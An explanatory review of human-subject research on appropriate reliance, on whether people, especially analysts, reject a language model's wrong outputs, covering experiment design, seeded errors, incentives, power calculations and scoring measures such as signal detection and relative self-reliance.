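# Do analysts reject a language model's wrong answers? Human-subject studies of appropriate reliance

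## What does it mean to reject a wrong output appropriately?

Appropriate reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting a system's output when it is correct and rejecting it when it is incorrect. Researchers study it by showing people outputs already known to be correct or incorrect and recording which ones they accept. The subject is older than language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but it now also concerns analysts in security, intelligence, business and research who work from model-generated text, verdicts and whole analyses, some of which are wrong.

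Suppose an analyst on a company's security team receives an alert that an account has copied a large archive to an outside address. A language model has already processed the logs and labeled the alert "benign, scheduled backup", with a paragraph of reasons. The analyst can accept this verdict and close the alert, correct it, or discard it and work through the logs from scratch. The backup schedule, one click away, shows that the job runs on Sundays, but today is Wednesday, so the verdict is wrong and somebody may be stealing data.

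Two facts matter here, whether the output was right and whether the analyst accepted it, and together they give four outcomes.

| | The analyst accepts | The analyst rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is correct** | Appropriate reliance: it was a backup, and the alert closes in seconds | Under-reliance: it was a backup, and an hour goes on investigating it |
| **The output is wrong** | Over-reliance: it was a theft, and the alert closes | Correct rejection, which is also appropriate reliance: it was a theft, and an investigation starts |

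The table follows one in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a 2024 review of about 50 papers on generative AI that Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu wrote for Microsoft. They attribute both kinds of failure to people misjudging their own ability relative to the system's. People over-rely when they overrate the system or underrate themselves, and under-rely when they do the opposite.

These definitions are common but not universally accepted. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, say that the literature does not define appropriate reliance well. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the usual definition lacks a formal statistical basis. They propose separating how often a person follows the AI from how well the person can tell one case from another.

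That separation explains why rejecting everything does not count as appropriate rejection. Suppose the model gets 90 of every 100 alerts right. An analyst who rejects all 100 verdicts never over-relies and catches all ten errors, but also discards the 90 correct verdicts, so the company gains nothing from the model. An analyst who accepts all 100 keeps the 90 but lets the ten errors through, and has likewise not distinguished wrong verdicts from right ones.

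A blanket policy is sometimes best, though. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, consider a system whose errors follow no pattern a person could detect. The person should always follow the system if it performs better than they do on average, and never follow it if it performs worse. Judging case by case helps only when something in the case reveals the error, as the backup schedule does.

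Studies also need separate counts of how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice, because a combined score can rise even when people catch no more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but participants overrode wrong advice no more often.

### Rejecting a wrong answer and finding the right one

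A correct rejection is a refusal or override of an output that is wrong, whether or not the person then finds the right answer. In a yes-or-no task, rejecting the wrong answer also identifies the right one, since if "benign" is wrong, "malicious" is right. In most analytic work, a person can reject a wrong answer and still reach another wrong one. The night-shift analyst may correctly reject "backup" as the explanation for the transfer, then wrongly blame a departing employee when the real cause was a stolen password.

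Researchers differ on how to classify cases where the person and the AI both start out wrong and the person ends up right. Schemmer and colleagues ask for the person's own answer before showing the advice, and count only cases where the two differ. They treat cases where both start out wrong and the person ends up right as collaboration, and leave them out of their measure of reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) set out all eight combinations of right and wrong for the first answer, the advice and the final answer. What they call the traditional view compares only the advice with the final answer, so it counts these cases as appropriate reliance.

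Another limitation of their eight rows is that they record each answer only as right or wrong, so an analyst who rejects a wrong verdict and settles on a different wrong one is put in the same row as an analyst who accepted the verdict. "Over-reliance" is a poor name for what the first analyst did. Passi and colleagues describe "correct self-reliance" as sticking to a right first answer against wrong advice, but their measure, the percentage of wrong outputs with which users disagree, is broader. It captures correct rejection in the wide sense, including rejections by people who never had the right answer.

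Asking for a first answer is still useful because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes in restating the definitions, researchers can't infer reliance when the person and the AI already agree. An analyst who had decided on "backup" before seeing the model's verdict has accepted a wrong output, but the model did not mislead them. The company's data is gone either way, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone studying how the model affects analysts' judgement.

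### Trust is something else

Analysts' trust in a tool is a limited guide to what they do with it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work still relies on, defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, and workload, self-confidence and the time available also affect it. An operator may therefore trust a system and still not use it because switching it on takes too much effort.

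Trust and reliance can differ in either direction. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still seems the best option. A client may also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. Questionnaires capture only part of this behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), what participants reported about relying on the AI correlated only moderately (r = 0.425) with how often they followed its advice. A sceptical survey answer is therefore weak evidence that the analyst would have caught the backup verdict.

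### From autopilots to generated text

The vocabulary comes from research on automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automated systems. Misuse means over-reliance, and disuse, which is rejecting what automation can do, corresponds to under-reliance. Lee and See give real examples of both. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control even as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

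Some automation researchers judged reliance by overall performance. Schemmer and colleagues recount one such argument, that if the automation is right 99% of the time and the human 50%, always relying on it is appropriate because performance improves. By that definition, reliance can be appropriate even if the person catches none of the automation's errors.

The experimental setting comes from psychologists who studied human advice. In their "judge-advisor system", an "advisor" makes a recommendation, and a "judge" chooses how to use it in a decision for which the judge is responsible. They mainly studied how much advice people accept. Early work on AI advice also focused on acceptance, and Schemmer and colleagues explain why this became a poor goal. A financial adviser on commission wants the client to buy and gains nothing if the client learns to tell good advice from bad, whereas an organisation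 that builds an AI advisor for its own decisions wants its staff to make that distinction. If they accept everything, the human and the AI together can never do better than the AI alone.

Experiments in which an AI advises people multiplied around 2020, according to Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Most used systems that predict a single label, such as a diagnosis code or a yes or no, which a person can accept or reject whole. People can rarely do that with generated text. An assessment may have its facts right and its inference wrong, and an analyst may keep two paragraphs, delete a third and adopt the framing of a fourth without noticing. Over a long exchange, it becomes hard to tell which ideas came from the analyst and which from the model. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the few experiments on language models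 had mostly asked people to judge factual statements true or false, a task in which people can still accept or reject an answer whole. For longer text, the four-outcome table works only after someone has divided the text into claims that can each be right or wrong.

Passi and colleagues consider it ineffective to grade reliance by outcome, because generated outputs are often partly correct and often nobody has an answer key. They prefer Fok and Weld's "strategy-graded" definition, under which reliance is appropriate if the AI could be *expected* to do better than the person. Fok and Weld imagine a human who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the human is unsure and follows the AI on the one occasion when it errs, grading by outcome counts this as inappropriate reliance, which seems harsh.

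The strategy-graded view is a persuasive way to judge a person, but it fits analysts less well. A model's strong track record is a reason to defer to it when a person has nothing better to go on, but the night-shift analyst has the schedule. The company also needs to know how many thefts got through, even if closing each alert looked reasonable at the time. So the outcome still has to be counted wherever an expert can later establish that an output was wrong, although accepting one wrong output does not show bad judgement.

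### What sets an analyst's work apart

Most of the evidence on appropriate reliance comes from people who are not analysts. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. These participants' situation differs from an analyst's in ways that could raise or lower the results.

An analyst normally has evidence to check the output against, such as logs, source reports, a database, or the papers that a summary claims to cover. With that evidence, an analyst can in principle detect many errors that a study participant who sees only a question and the model's answer cannot. But checking takes time, and analysts work to deadlines. Passi and colleagues warn that when verification takes a lot of effort, users often treat an output's fluency, length and speed as signs that it is accurate.

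The work also ends in a written product that someone else acts on, such as a commander, a client or a board. A wrong sentence can survive in a report because the sentences around it are sound, and the reader may not know that a model wrote it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases, all from a language model. Lawyers are not analysts in the usual sense, but their situation was much like an analyst's. Records existed that would have exposed the error, and a judge had to rule on the document they submitted.

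One worry voiced inside the American intelligence community in June 2026 is that analysts under time pressure or a heavy workload may accept generated content uncritically. They would then be judging the machine's interpretation of the evidence instead of interpreting it themselves. Text that sounds authoritative adds to the danger because analysts may give it more weight than it deserves. This worry rests on argument rather than experiment. It is plausible, but so is the more hopeful argument that intelligence analysts' training in weighing sources and looking for rival explanations should make them better than most people at spotting a confidently stated falsehood. Only a test with working analysts can show whether deadlines or training have the stronger effect.

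### Off-the-shelf and improved outputs

An off-the-shelf output, such as the verdict "benign, scheduled backup", is what a released model produces by default, without changes to help users judge it. An improved output is one that somebody has changed to make it more accurate or easier to judge. Developers can change the model, for instance by training it to express doubt when doubt is warranted. They can also change only the presentation, for instance by showing the backup schedule next to the verdict or requiring an extra click before the alert closes. Ibrahim and colleagues make the same distinction between model-level and system-level measures.

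Changing the model alters which errors reach the analyst, while changing the presentation affects only the chance that the analyst notices them. Suppose the old model gets ten verdicts in 100 wrong and the analyst rejects five of the ten. A more accurate replacement gets four wrong, and the analyst, who has grown used to good answers, rejects one. The company is better off because three errors now get through instead of five, but the analyst catches only a quarter of the wrong verdicts instead of half. Whether the new output is better therefore depends on whether one measures the number of errors that get through or the share that the analyst rejects.

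Errors also differ in origin. A natural error is one the model produced without being asked to err. A seeded error is one that experimenters wrote, altered or prompted for, so they know in advance that it is wrong. The backup verdict would be a natural error if the model had misread the logs, and a seeded one if an experimenter had rewritten a correct verdict of "malicious".

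## How is such an experiment built?

To find out whether analysts would catch the mistaken backup verdict, an experimenter could collect a few dozen alerts, attach a model's verdict to each, and ask analysts to close the alert or investigate it. The share of wrong verdicts they reject will depend on the analysts and the model, but also on choices the experimenter made beforehand, such as how many of the verdicts were wrong and what the analysts earned for spotting them.

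### Deciding which outputs are wrong

For an old alert, a finished investigation may show whether the model's verdict was wrong. Often no such record exists, so researchers ask experts, who may disagree. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists X-rays of 40 dogs, along with an image model's verdicts on whether each of 33 findings was present. Between 10 and 13 expert radiologists had already labelled each image, and the answer key counted a finding as present if at least half of them had marked it. Their agreement was weak (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), partly because the researchers had favoured images that divided the experts. A participant who rightly overrules the model can still be marked wrong under such a key if most of the experts made the same mistake as the model. The researchers therefore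 also ran a separate analysis of the findings on which they expected the least disagreement.

Scoring rules can distort results too. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowd workers to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. Some had help from an AI fact-checker that searched the web and gave a verdict on each sentence. Raters could answer "can't confidently assess", which the researchers scored as an error. But an analyst who responds to a wrong verdict with "I can't confirm this" has refused to accept it, so the rule undercounts correct rejections. The researchers also sorted cases only by whether the fact-checker's verdict was right. As they acknowledge, a wrong verdict can come with sound evidence, and a rater who follows that evidence may reach the right answer.

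### Natural and seeded errors

Jain and colleagues studied natural errors, since their fact-checker misjudged 12.3% of the sentences without the researchers planting any mistakes. Natural errors also occur in systems already in use. The 2020 paper *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined call workers who screened incoming cases with a tool that sometimes miscalculated the risk score. Among cases that the tool wrongly marked for mandatory screening-in, workers screened in 57% and overrode the tool on the rest. Researchers who study natural errors don't have to guess what a realistic mistake looks like, but they can't choose which cases it affects.

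Collecting natural errors takes a lot of work. If a model is right 95% of the time, an experimenter must check about 120 outputs to find six wrong ones. Seeding errors takes less work and provides the answer key. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) tabulates the ways researchers have introduced errors. One team inserted plausible misinformation into a model's quiz answers, article summaries and trip plans. Another mixed invented answers with correct ones in a chatbot's help on a difficult quiz. Two studies discussed later, a phishing trial with synthetic errors and a document-extraction study with false answers, also depend on how realistic such errors are.

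A seeded error must be something a competent person might believe, such as the verdict "scheduled backup" for a server that runs backups. It must also resemble the correct outputs in style. If every correct verdict runs to 80 words and cites two log entries, while the wrong ones are short and cite none, participants can reject the wrong ones by length alone, and the experimenter will mistake this for good judgement. Blanchard and colleagues note that correct and hallucinated answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent, so seeded errors should match correct answers in all three.

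One way to achieve this is to take a correct output and change as little as possible. The experimenter replaces "malicious" with "benign" and rewrites the one reason that supported it, leaving the length, tone and layout alone. The edit can leave a contradiction, however. If the output still mentions that the transfer happened outside the backup window, the edited verdict is easier to catch than a consistent mistake would be.

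Another way is to have the same model argue for both answers. Jain and colleagues did something close to this for a condition in which raters saw a debate. They ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, scored the outputs with a second model trained on human preferences, and kept the best output calling the sentence accurate and the best calling it inaccurate. One of the two had to be wrong, but both had the same format and had passed the same quality filter. Experimenters can test any of these methods by asking a few people to guess which outputs are wrong without seeing any evidence. If the guesses beat chance, something in the text reveals the errors.

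Seeding also lets the experimenter show the same alert with a right verdict to some analysts and a wrong verdict to others, so a difference in how the two groups respond cannot be due to the difficulty of the alert.

The drawback is that real errors do not fall at random, because models often go wrong on the same cases as people. Among the sentences the fact-checker was least confident about, raters working without AI judged 71.3% correctly when the fact-checker was right, but only 61.5% when it was wrong. An experimenter who spreads errors evenly over easy and hard alerts will make many of them easy to catch, and will probably overestimate how often analysts reject wrong answers.

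The larger problem is seeding an error the real model would never make. A model that can read the backup schedule may never confuse Wednesday with Sunday, but it may misread an unfamiliar log format. Analysts might catch every seeded mistake about the day and miss the log errors they see in real work. The company would learn that analysts check schedules, but not how many thefts go undetected.

### How many outputs should be wrong?

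Experimenters usually want more errors than a good model makes, because each wrong output gives them a chance to observe a correct rejection. But people who see many errors may start to treat the tool differently.

For *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) recruited 577 American adults through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, and showed each of them ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The researchers split participants into six groups, which differed in how many of the ten attempts contained induced errors (one, three or five) and in whether those errors fell on the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants earned ten cents each time they correctly predicted whether the tool would succeed, and then saw a summary of its results.

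In the second phase, participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price for each task, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Participants did not learn until the end whether their own attempts had succeeded, so the first phase remained their main evidence about the tool.

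Participants bid less after seeing more errors. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five, and both decreases were statistically significant (p = 0.009 and p = 0.028). If the tool had kept its earlier success rates, the chance to win 50 cents would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so the error rates alone would justify a drop of 20 cents, but bids fell by only six. However, participants wrote their own prompts in the second phase, so their bids may also reflect how well they thought they could use the tool.

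The researchers also expected errors on easy diagrams to deter people more than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple tasks seems unpredictable. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.161). Seeing several errors did not widen the gap. They also predicted that easy errors would lower bids at least as much as two additional hard ones, within a margin of five cents. The results supported this for three easy errors compared with five hard ones, but the comparison of one easy error with three hard ones narrowly missed significance.

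This does not rule out an effect of difficulty. The study had at least 80% power to detect a difference of about five cents, so it could easily have missed a difference of one or two cents. Difficulty did affect how participants' stated expectations of the tool changed. In an exploratory analysis, it also affected the bids of participants who rarely or never follow AI-related content and had seen five errors.

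Anthis and colleagues measured willingness to pay for later use, so their experiment cannot show whether people who had seen five errors would have caught a sixth. It does show that the error rate itself affects participants, at least when they find out which outputs were wrong. If half of an experiment's outputs are wrong and participants know it, they may reject more outputs, both correct and wrong.

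Making errors rare creates a different problem, because people may miss a larger share of them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, even though they knew the proportion. The miss rate fell as cancerous cells became more common. The students received no AI advice, so the result applies to wrong outputs only by analogy. If it carries over, an experiment in which half the outputs are wrong will overestimate the share of errors people catch in a job where one output in 20 is wrong.

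Practice rounds may also affect the results. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, cancerous cells always made up 20% of the images people labelled without feedback. When the researchers raised the share among images with feedback from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the images without feedback. A training round with many wrong verdicts could similarly make analysts more alert than they would be on an ordinary night.

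### Answering before or after seeing the output

In most experiments, participants give their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of someone, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation. To confirm that they had read the explanation, they had to pick out the features it highlighted. Finally, they made their prediction and rated their confidence again, so the researchers could see who changed their mind after the advice.

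Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had participants answer before seeing the advice and four showed the advice from the start; some used both orders. But committing to an answer first may change how people treat the advice.

Fogliato and colleagues tested this by showing eleven radiologists the model's output together with the X-ray and having eight others make a provisional diagnosis first. When the model flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the output from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. The radiologists who diagnosed first revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, equal to about 5% of the number on which they had initially disagreed with the model.

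The effect on wrong verdicts is less certain. On the findings with the most dependable answer key, when the model was wrong, radiologists who saw its verdicts immediately were right 62% of the time, and those who answered first were right 66% of the time. The standard errors are two and four percentage points, so the gap could be chance, though it is in the expected direction. The night-shift analyst opens an alert already labelled "benign" and has no first answer to defend, so answer-first experiments may underestimate how often such an analyst accepts a wrong verdict.

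### A control arm without AI

Researchers can show the AI's output immediately and still learn what people would have done alone by giving the same cases to a separate group without AI. In the low-confidence cases above, unassisted raters were wrong on 38.5% of the sentences that the fact-checker misjudged. If assisted raters had been wrong on 40% of them, the fact-checker would be to blame for few of those mistakes, because nearly all of them would have happened without it.

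For this reason, Jain and colleagues count over-reliance only when assisted raters do worse than unassisted ones on the cases the AI gets wrong. This definition is narrower than counting every wrong output that raters accept, since it measures only the harm the AI added. A company counting missed thefts needs the total number of accepted errors, while one deciding whether to buy the tool needs the difference between assisted and unassisted raters.

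The control group has to work at the same time as the other groups and have access to the same evidence. In the fact-checking study, unassisted raters reached 75.1% accuracy in the first wave and 82.7% in the third, after more practice. The researchers ran a new control group in each wave. If they had compared assisted raters from the third wave with the first control group, they would have credited the AI with improvement that came from practice. The unassisted raters could also search the web. Otherwise, any benefit from the fact-checker might have come just from having search results to read.

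### Warnings and pay

Instructions can make people more suspicious than they would be at work. Jain and colleagues told every assisted rater that the fact-checker was still learning and could make mistakes, and repeated the warning beside its output, so their experiment cannot show how people behave without a warning. The warning may have had little effect, since Blanchard and colleagues found weak and mixed evidence that general warnings change behaviour. In one study they reviewed, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far they followed its diagnostic advice.

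The task itself can also alert participants to possible errors. People normally use a chatbot to finish something, and they seldom assess whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. An experimenter who asks "Do you accept this verdict?" 40 times supplies that prompt. In a more realistic test, the analyst would write the incident report, and the experimenter would then check whether the wrong verdict remained in it. One team in Blanchard and colleagues' review came close to this by recording whether people copied, added to, edited or corrected generated text.

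Pay matters because checking takes effort. A crowd worker on a fixed fee per task earns more per hour by accepting each output without checking it. Jain and colleagues paid by the hour and asked for quality over quantity. This removes that temptation, but also the time pressure that analysts face. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers and found that only 52 mentioned bonuses and 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results.

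Bonuses for accuracy have had mixed effects. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes an experiment in which each participant worked for a high bonus in one half and a low bonus in the other. According to Jain and colleagues, the higher bonus reduced over-reliance. In their own study, raters who reached 80% accuracy received a bonus equal to their hourly pay. The bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy from about 61% to 67% on the sentences that the fact-checker misjudged, but assisted raters still over-relied.

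A bonus can also reduce reliance of every kind. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), average reliance on AI advice was 0.505 without a bonus, but 0.130 and 0.199 under two bonus schemes. Reliance fell on every type of item, including those where people and the AI performed equally well, and some participants' comments suggested they were gaming the scheme. An experimenter who looked only at wrong outputs might conclude that people had become better at spotting errors, when they had largely stopped following the advice.

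### Who takes part

Crowd workers are easy to recruit in large numbers, and the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged about 309 participants. Professionals are harder to recruit. Fogliato and colleagues selected 24 radiologists from one company, and 19 completed the study.

But professionals know which mistakes would do harm. On findings that were not critical, radiologists who saw the model's flag from the start reported the finding more often than those who answered before seeing it (76% against 65%). On findings that needed urgent care, the gap almost disappeared (67% against 65%), perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully themselves. Crowd workers who do not know which findings are dangerous could not make that distinction. Results from them may therefore be a poor guide to where analysts will be careful, as well as to how careful they are overall.

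### A design worked through

Suppose a security company wants to test a new display that puts the backup schedule next to the model's verdict. It randomly assigns analysts to three arms, all with access to the logs. The first arm has no AI, the second sees the model's verdicts in the standard display, and the third sees the same verdicts in the new display. Comparing the second and third arms shows whether the new display helps analysts reject more of the wrong verdicts. Comparing their accuracy with the first arm's on the same alerts shows whether analysts do better with the model than without it. If the company had changed the model instead of the display, the two models might err on different alerts, which would make the comparison harder to interpret.

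The company expects analysts to reject 30% of wrong verdicts with the ordinary display and hopes for 45% with the new one. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size if it is real. It also wants to test at the 5% level, so that a display with no effect would appear to have one only 5% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of independent judgements of wrong verdicts needed in each arm is

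n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55] / (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 160.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The term in square brackets measures the chance variation in the two rejection rates, and the denominator is the square of the difference the company hopes to find.

Six judgements from one analyst give less information than one judgement from each of six analysts, because a sceptical analyst will tend to reject most of the wrong verdicts and a trusting one will tend to accept most of them. If each analyst judges six wrong verdicts and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.2, the number of judgements needed per arm grows by a factor of 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2, from 160 to about 320. The company then needs about 54 analysts per arm, or 162 in all, instead of the 27 per arm that would be enough if the judgements were independent.

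Detecting a smaller improvement would take far more analysts. For a rise from 30% to 35%, the same calculation gives about 458 per arm, more than the average experiment in Raees and Papangelis's review recruited in total.

These numbers exclude the correct verdicts that analysts also have to judge. When a smaller share of verdicts is wrong, each analyst must read more verdicts to encounter six wrong ones.

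| Share of verdicts that are wrong | Verdicts each analyst judges | Total judgements per arm | Judgements of wrong verdicts | Equivalent independent judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 648 | 324 | 162 |
| 20% | 30 | 1,620 | 324 | 162 |
| 10% | 60 | 3,240 | 324 | 162 |
| 5% | 120 | 6,480 | 324 | 162 |

Here, a paper that reports 6,480 judgements per arm contains no more evidence about correct rejection than one that reports 648, because the additional judgements show only how often people reject correct verdicts. Fogliato and colleagues collected about 25,000 diagnoses, but from only 19 radiologists, so they estimated their power to detect a one-point difference in agreement with the model at about 60%.

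An experiment with a realistic error rate also takes longer, because analysts must check many verdicts to see enough wrong ones. Jain and colleagues' raters checked about 14 sentences an hour, and at that pace an analyst would need more than four hours to check 60 verdicts. The company could shorten the experiment by making more of the verdicts wrong, but analysts may then behave less as they do at work.

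The calculation also leaves out the choice of errors. If all 54 analysts in an arm see the same six wrong verdicts, one obvious mistake can raise the measured rejection rate, and recruiting more analysts will not correct this. The company would do better to prepare several dozen wrong verdicts and give each analyst a different set of six.

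## How is a correct rejection scored?

After the analysts finish, the security company has a list of verdicts, each known to be right or wrong, and a record of what each analyst did with them. The company can score this record in many ways, and different methods can rank the same two analysts in opposite orders.

Suppose analysts X and Y each judge the same 100 verdicts, of which 70 are correct and 30 are wrong.

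| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts accepted | 63 | 42 |
| Correct verdicts rejected | 7 | 28 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 18 | 9 |
| Wrong verdicts rejected | 12 | 21 |
| Right judgments in all | 75 | 63 |

The most direct measure is the acceptance rate on wrong outputs:

acceptance rate on wrong outputs = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

This rate is 18/30 (60%) for X and 9/30 (30%) for Y. Y looks far better by this measure, which doesn't count the 28 correct verdicts that Y rejected.

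Counting all right judgments, X scores 75 and Y scores 63. Accepting every verdict would have scored 70, so by this count Y did worse than someone who made no effort to judge. The total depends heavily on how many of the verdicts are wrong, though. If only ten of the 100 had been wrong and X had accepted and rejected at the same rates, X would have made 85 right judgments, five fewer than someone who accepted everything. Decision accuracy, the share of final answers that are right, has the same weakness, yet 16 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report it.

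Y catches nine more errors than X but also opens 21 more needless investigations. Y is therefore the better analyst for the company if missing a data theft does more harm than 21/9, or about 2.3, needless investigations, which it probably does.

### Sensitivity and readiness to reject

Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates two reasons why X and Y differ. It assumes that each verdict seems more or less suspicious to an analyst, who rejects it if the suspicion exceeds a personal threshold. Wrong verdicts seem more suspicious than correct ones on average, but the levels of suspicion overlap.

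Let H be the share of wrong outputs a person rejects and F the share of correct outputs the person rejects. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average suspicion aroused by wrong outputs and the average aroused by correct ones. It is zero for someone who cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, and a higher value means the person is less ready to reject.

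X rejects 40% of the wrong verdicts and 10% of the correct ones:

d' = −0.253 − (−1.282) ≈ 1.03 and c = −(−0.253 − 1.282) / 2 ≈ 0.77.

Y rejects 70% of the wrong verdicts and 40% of the correct ones:

d' = 0.524 − (−0.253) ≈ 0.78 and c = −(0.524 − 0.253) / 2 ≈ −0.14.

Y catches more errors than X because Y rejects more verdicts overall, but Y is worse at telling wrong verdicts from correct ones. If X kept the same sensitivity but lowered the threshold for rejection enough to catch 21 errors, X would also reject about 21 or 22 correct verdicts, compared with Y's 28. The company might gain more by persuading X to be less trusting than by hiring another analyst like Y.

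That calculation assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for wrong and correct verdicts, which may be false. Small samples can also make d' infinite. An analyst who sees six wrong verdicts and rejects them all has H = 1, and z(1) is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of wrong verdicts, giving 6.5/7, or 0.93, but with so few verdicts the correction itself changes the score. Planting obvious mistakes inflates both d' and the rejection rate.

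### Did the model change anyone's mind?

None of the scores so far shows whether the model influenced the analyst. For that, researchers need the analyst's first answer. Suppose X named a likely cause for each alert before seeing the verdict, choosing from several possible causes. X's 100 decisions might then break down like this:

| X's first answer | Model's verdict | Cases | X accepts | X rejects |
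|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| Wrong | Correct | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong, but different from the verdict | Wrong | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong, and the same as the verdict | Wrong | 12 | 11 | 1 |

Two simple measures ignore whether the model was right:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's / all answers

switch fraction = answers changed to match the AI's / cases where the first answer differed from the AI's

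X's agreement fraction is 81/100, which includes 60 cases in which X had already reached the model's answer. The switch fraction counts only the 38 cases in which X and the model began with different answers. X moved to the model's answer in 21 of them, or 55%. But an analyst who adopted all 18 of the wrong verdicts in this group and only three of the 20 correct ones would also score 21/38.

Schemmer and colleagues' two measures bring correctness back in. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* gives them in this form:

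relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers changed to match correct advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

X has a RAIR of 14/20, or 0.70, and an RSR of 8/10, or 0.80. The RSR is high even though X rejected only 40% of the wrong verdicts, because it counts only the ten cases in which X began with the right answer. In the other 20 cases with wrong verdicts, X's initial answer was also wrong.

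When a question has more than two possible answers, the person and the AI can be wrong in different ways, and the person can still adopt the AI's mistake or refuse it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, count these cases. They gave about 400 American crowd workers logic questions from the entrance test for law schools, each with five options, and asked them to answer before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI. Their wider measure is

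widened RSR = refusals of advice that was no better than the first answer / all cases where the advice differed from the first answer and was no better

For X this is (8 + 3)/18, or 0.61. The change matters in the researchers' own data, because participants' first answers were right only 36% of the time and the researchers chose right or wrong advice at random. The original RSR would therefore have discarded nearly two-thirds of the cases with wrong advice.

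Bo and colleagues argue that swapping one wrong answer for another brings no improvement and deprives the person of a chance to learn by working through the problem. Their version comes closer to correct rejection, but it gives equal credit for keeping a wrong answer and keeping a right one. It also leaves out the 12 cases in which X and the model made the same mistake, and X accepted the wrong verdict in 11 of them. Depending on the scoring rule, the same analyst resists wrong verdicts at a rate of 0.80, 0.61 or 0.40.

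Published figures for "over-reliance" vary just as widely. Raees and Papangelis define it as the number of right first answers that people change to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by the number of cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. For X that is 2/38, or 5%, although X accepted 60% of the wrong verdicts. The denominator includes cases where the AI was right, so the figure can fall just because the AI makes fewer errors. Over-reliance percentages from two papers are comparable only if both use the same denominator.

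### A single ratio

Bo and colleagues also combine the two kinds of reliance in one number:

appropriate reliance ratio = RAIR / (1 − widened RSR)

They call the numerator "relative LLM reliance", but it is the same as RAIR for questions with one right answer. The denominator is the rate at which people adopt advice that does not help them. A ratio of 1 means people adopt good and bad advice equally often, and a higher ratio means they adopt good advice more often. X's ratio is 0.70/0.39, or 1.8. The researchers used this ratio to compare three interventions, most of which reduced reliance without making it more appropriate.

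Dividing the share of correct advice a person adopts by the share of wrong advice they adopt can favour extreme caution. Someone who adopts 10% of the correct advice and 2% of the wrong advice scores 5, while someone who adopts all of the correct advice and 25% of the wrong advice scores 4. Few organisations would prefer the first person, who does not adopt 90% of the model's correct answers.

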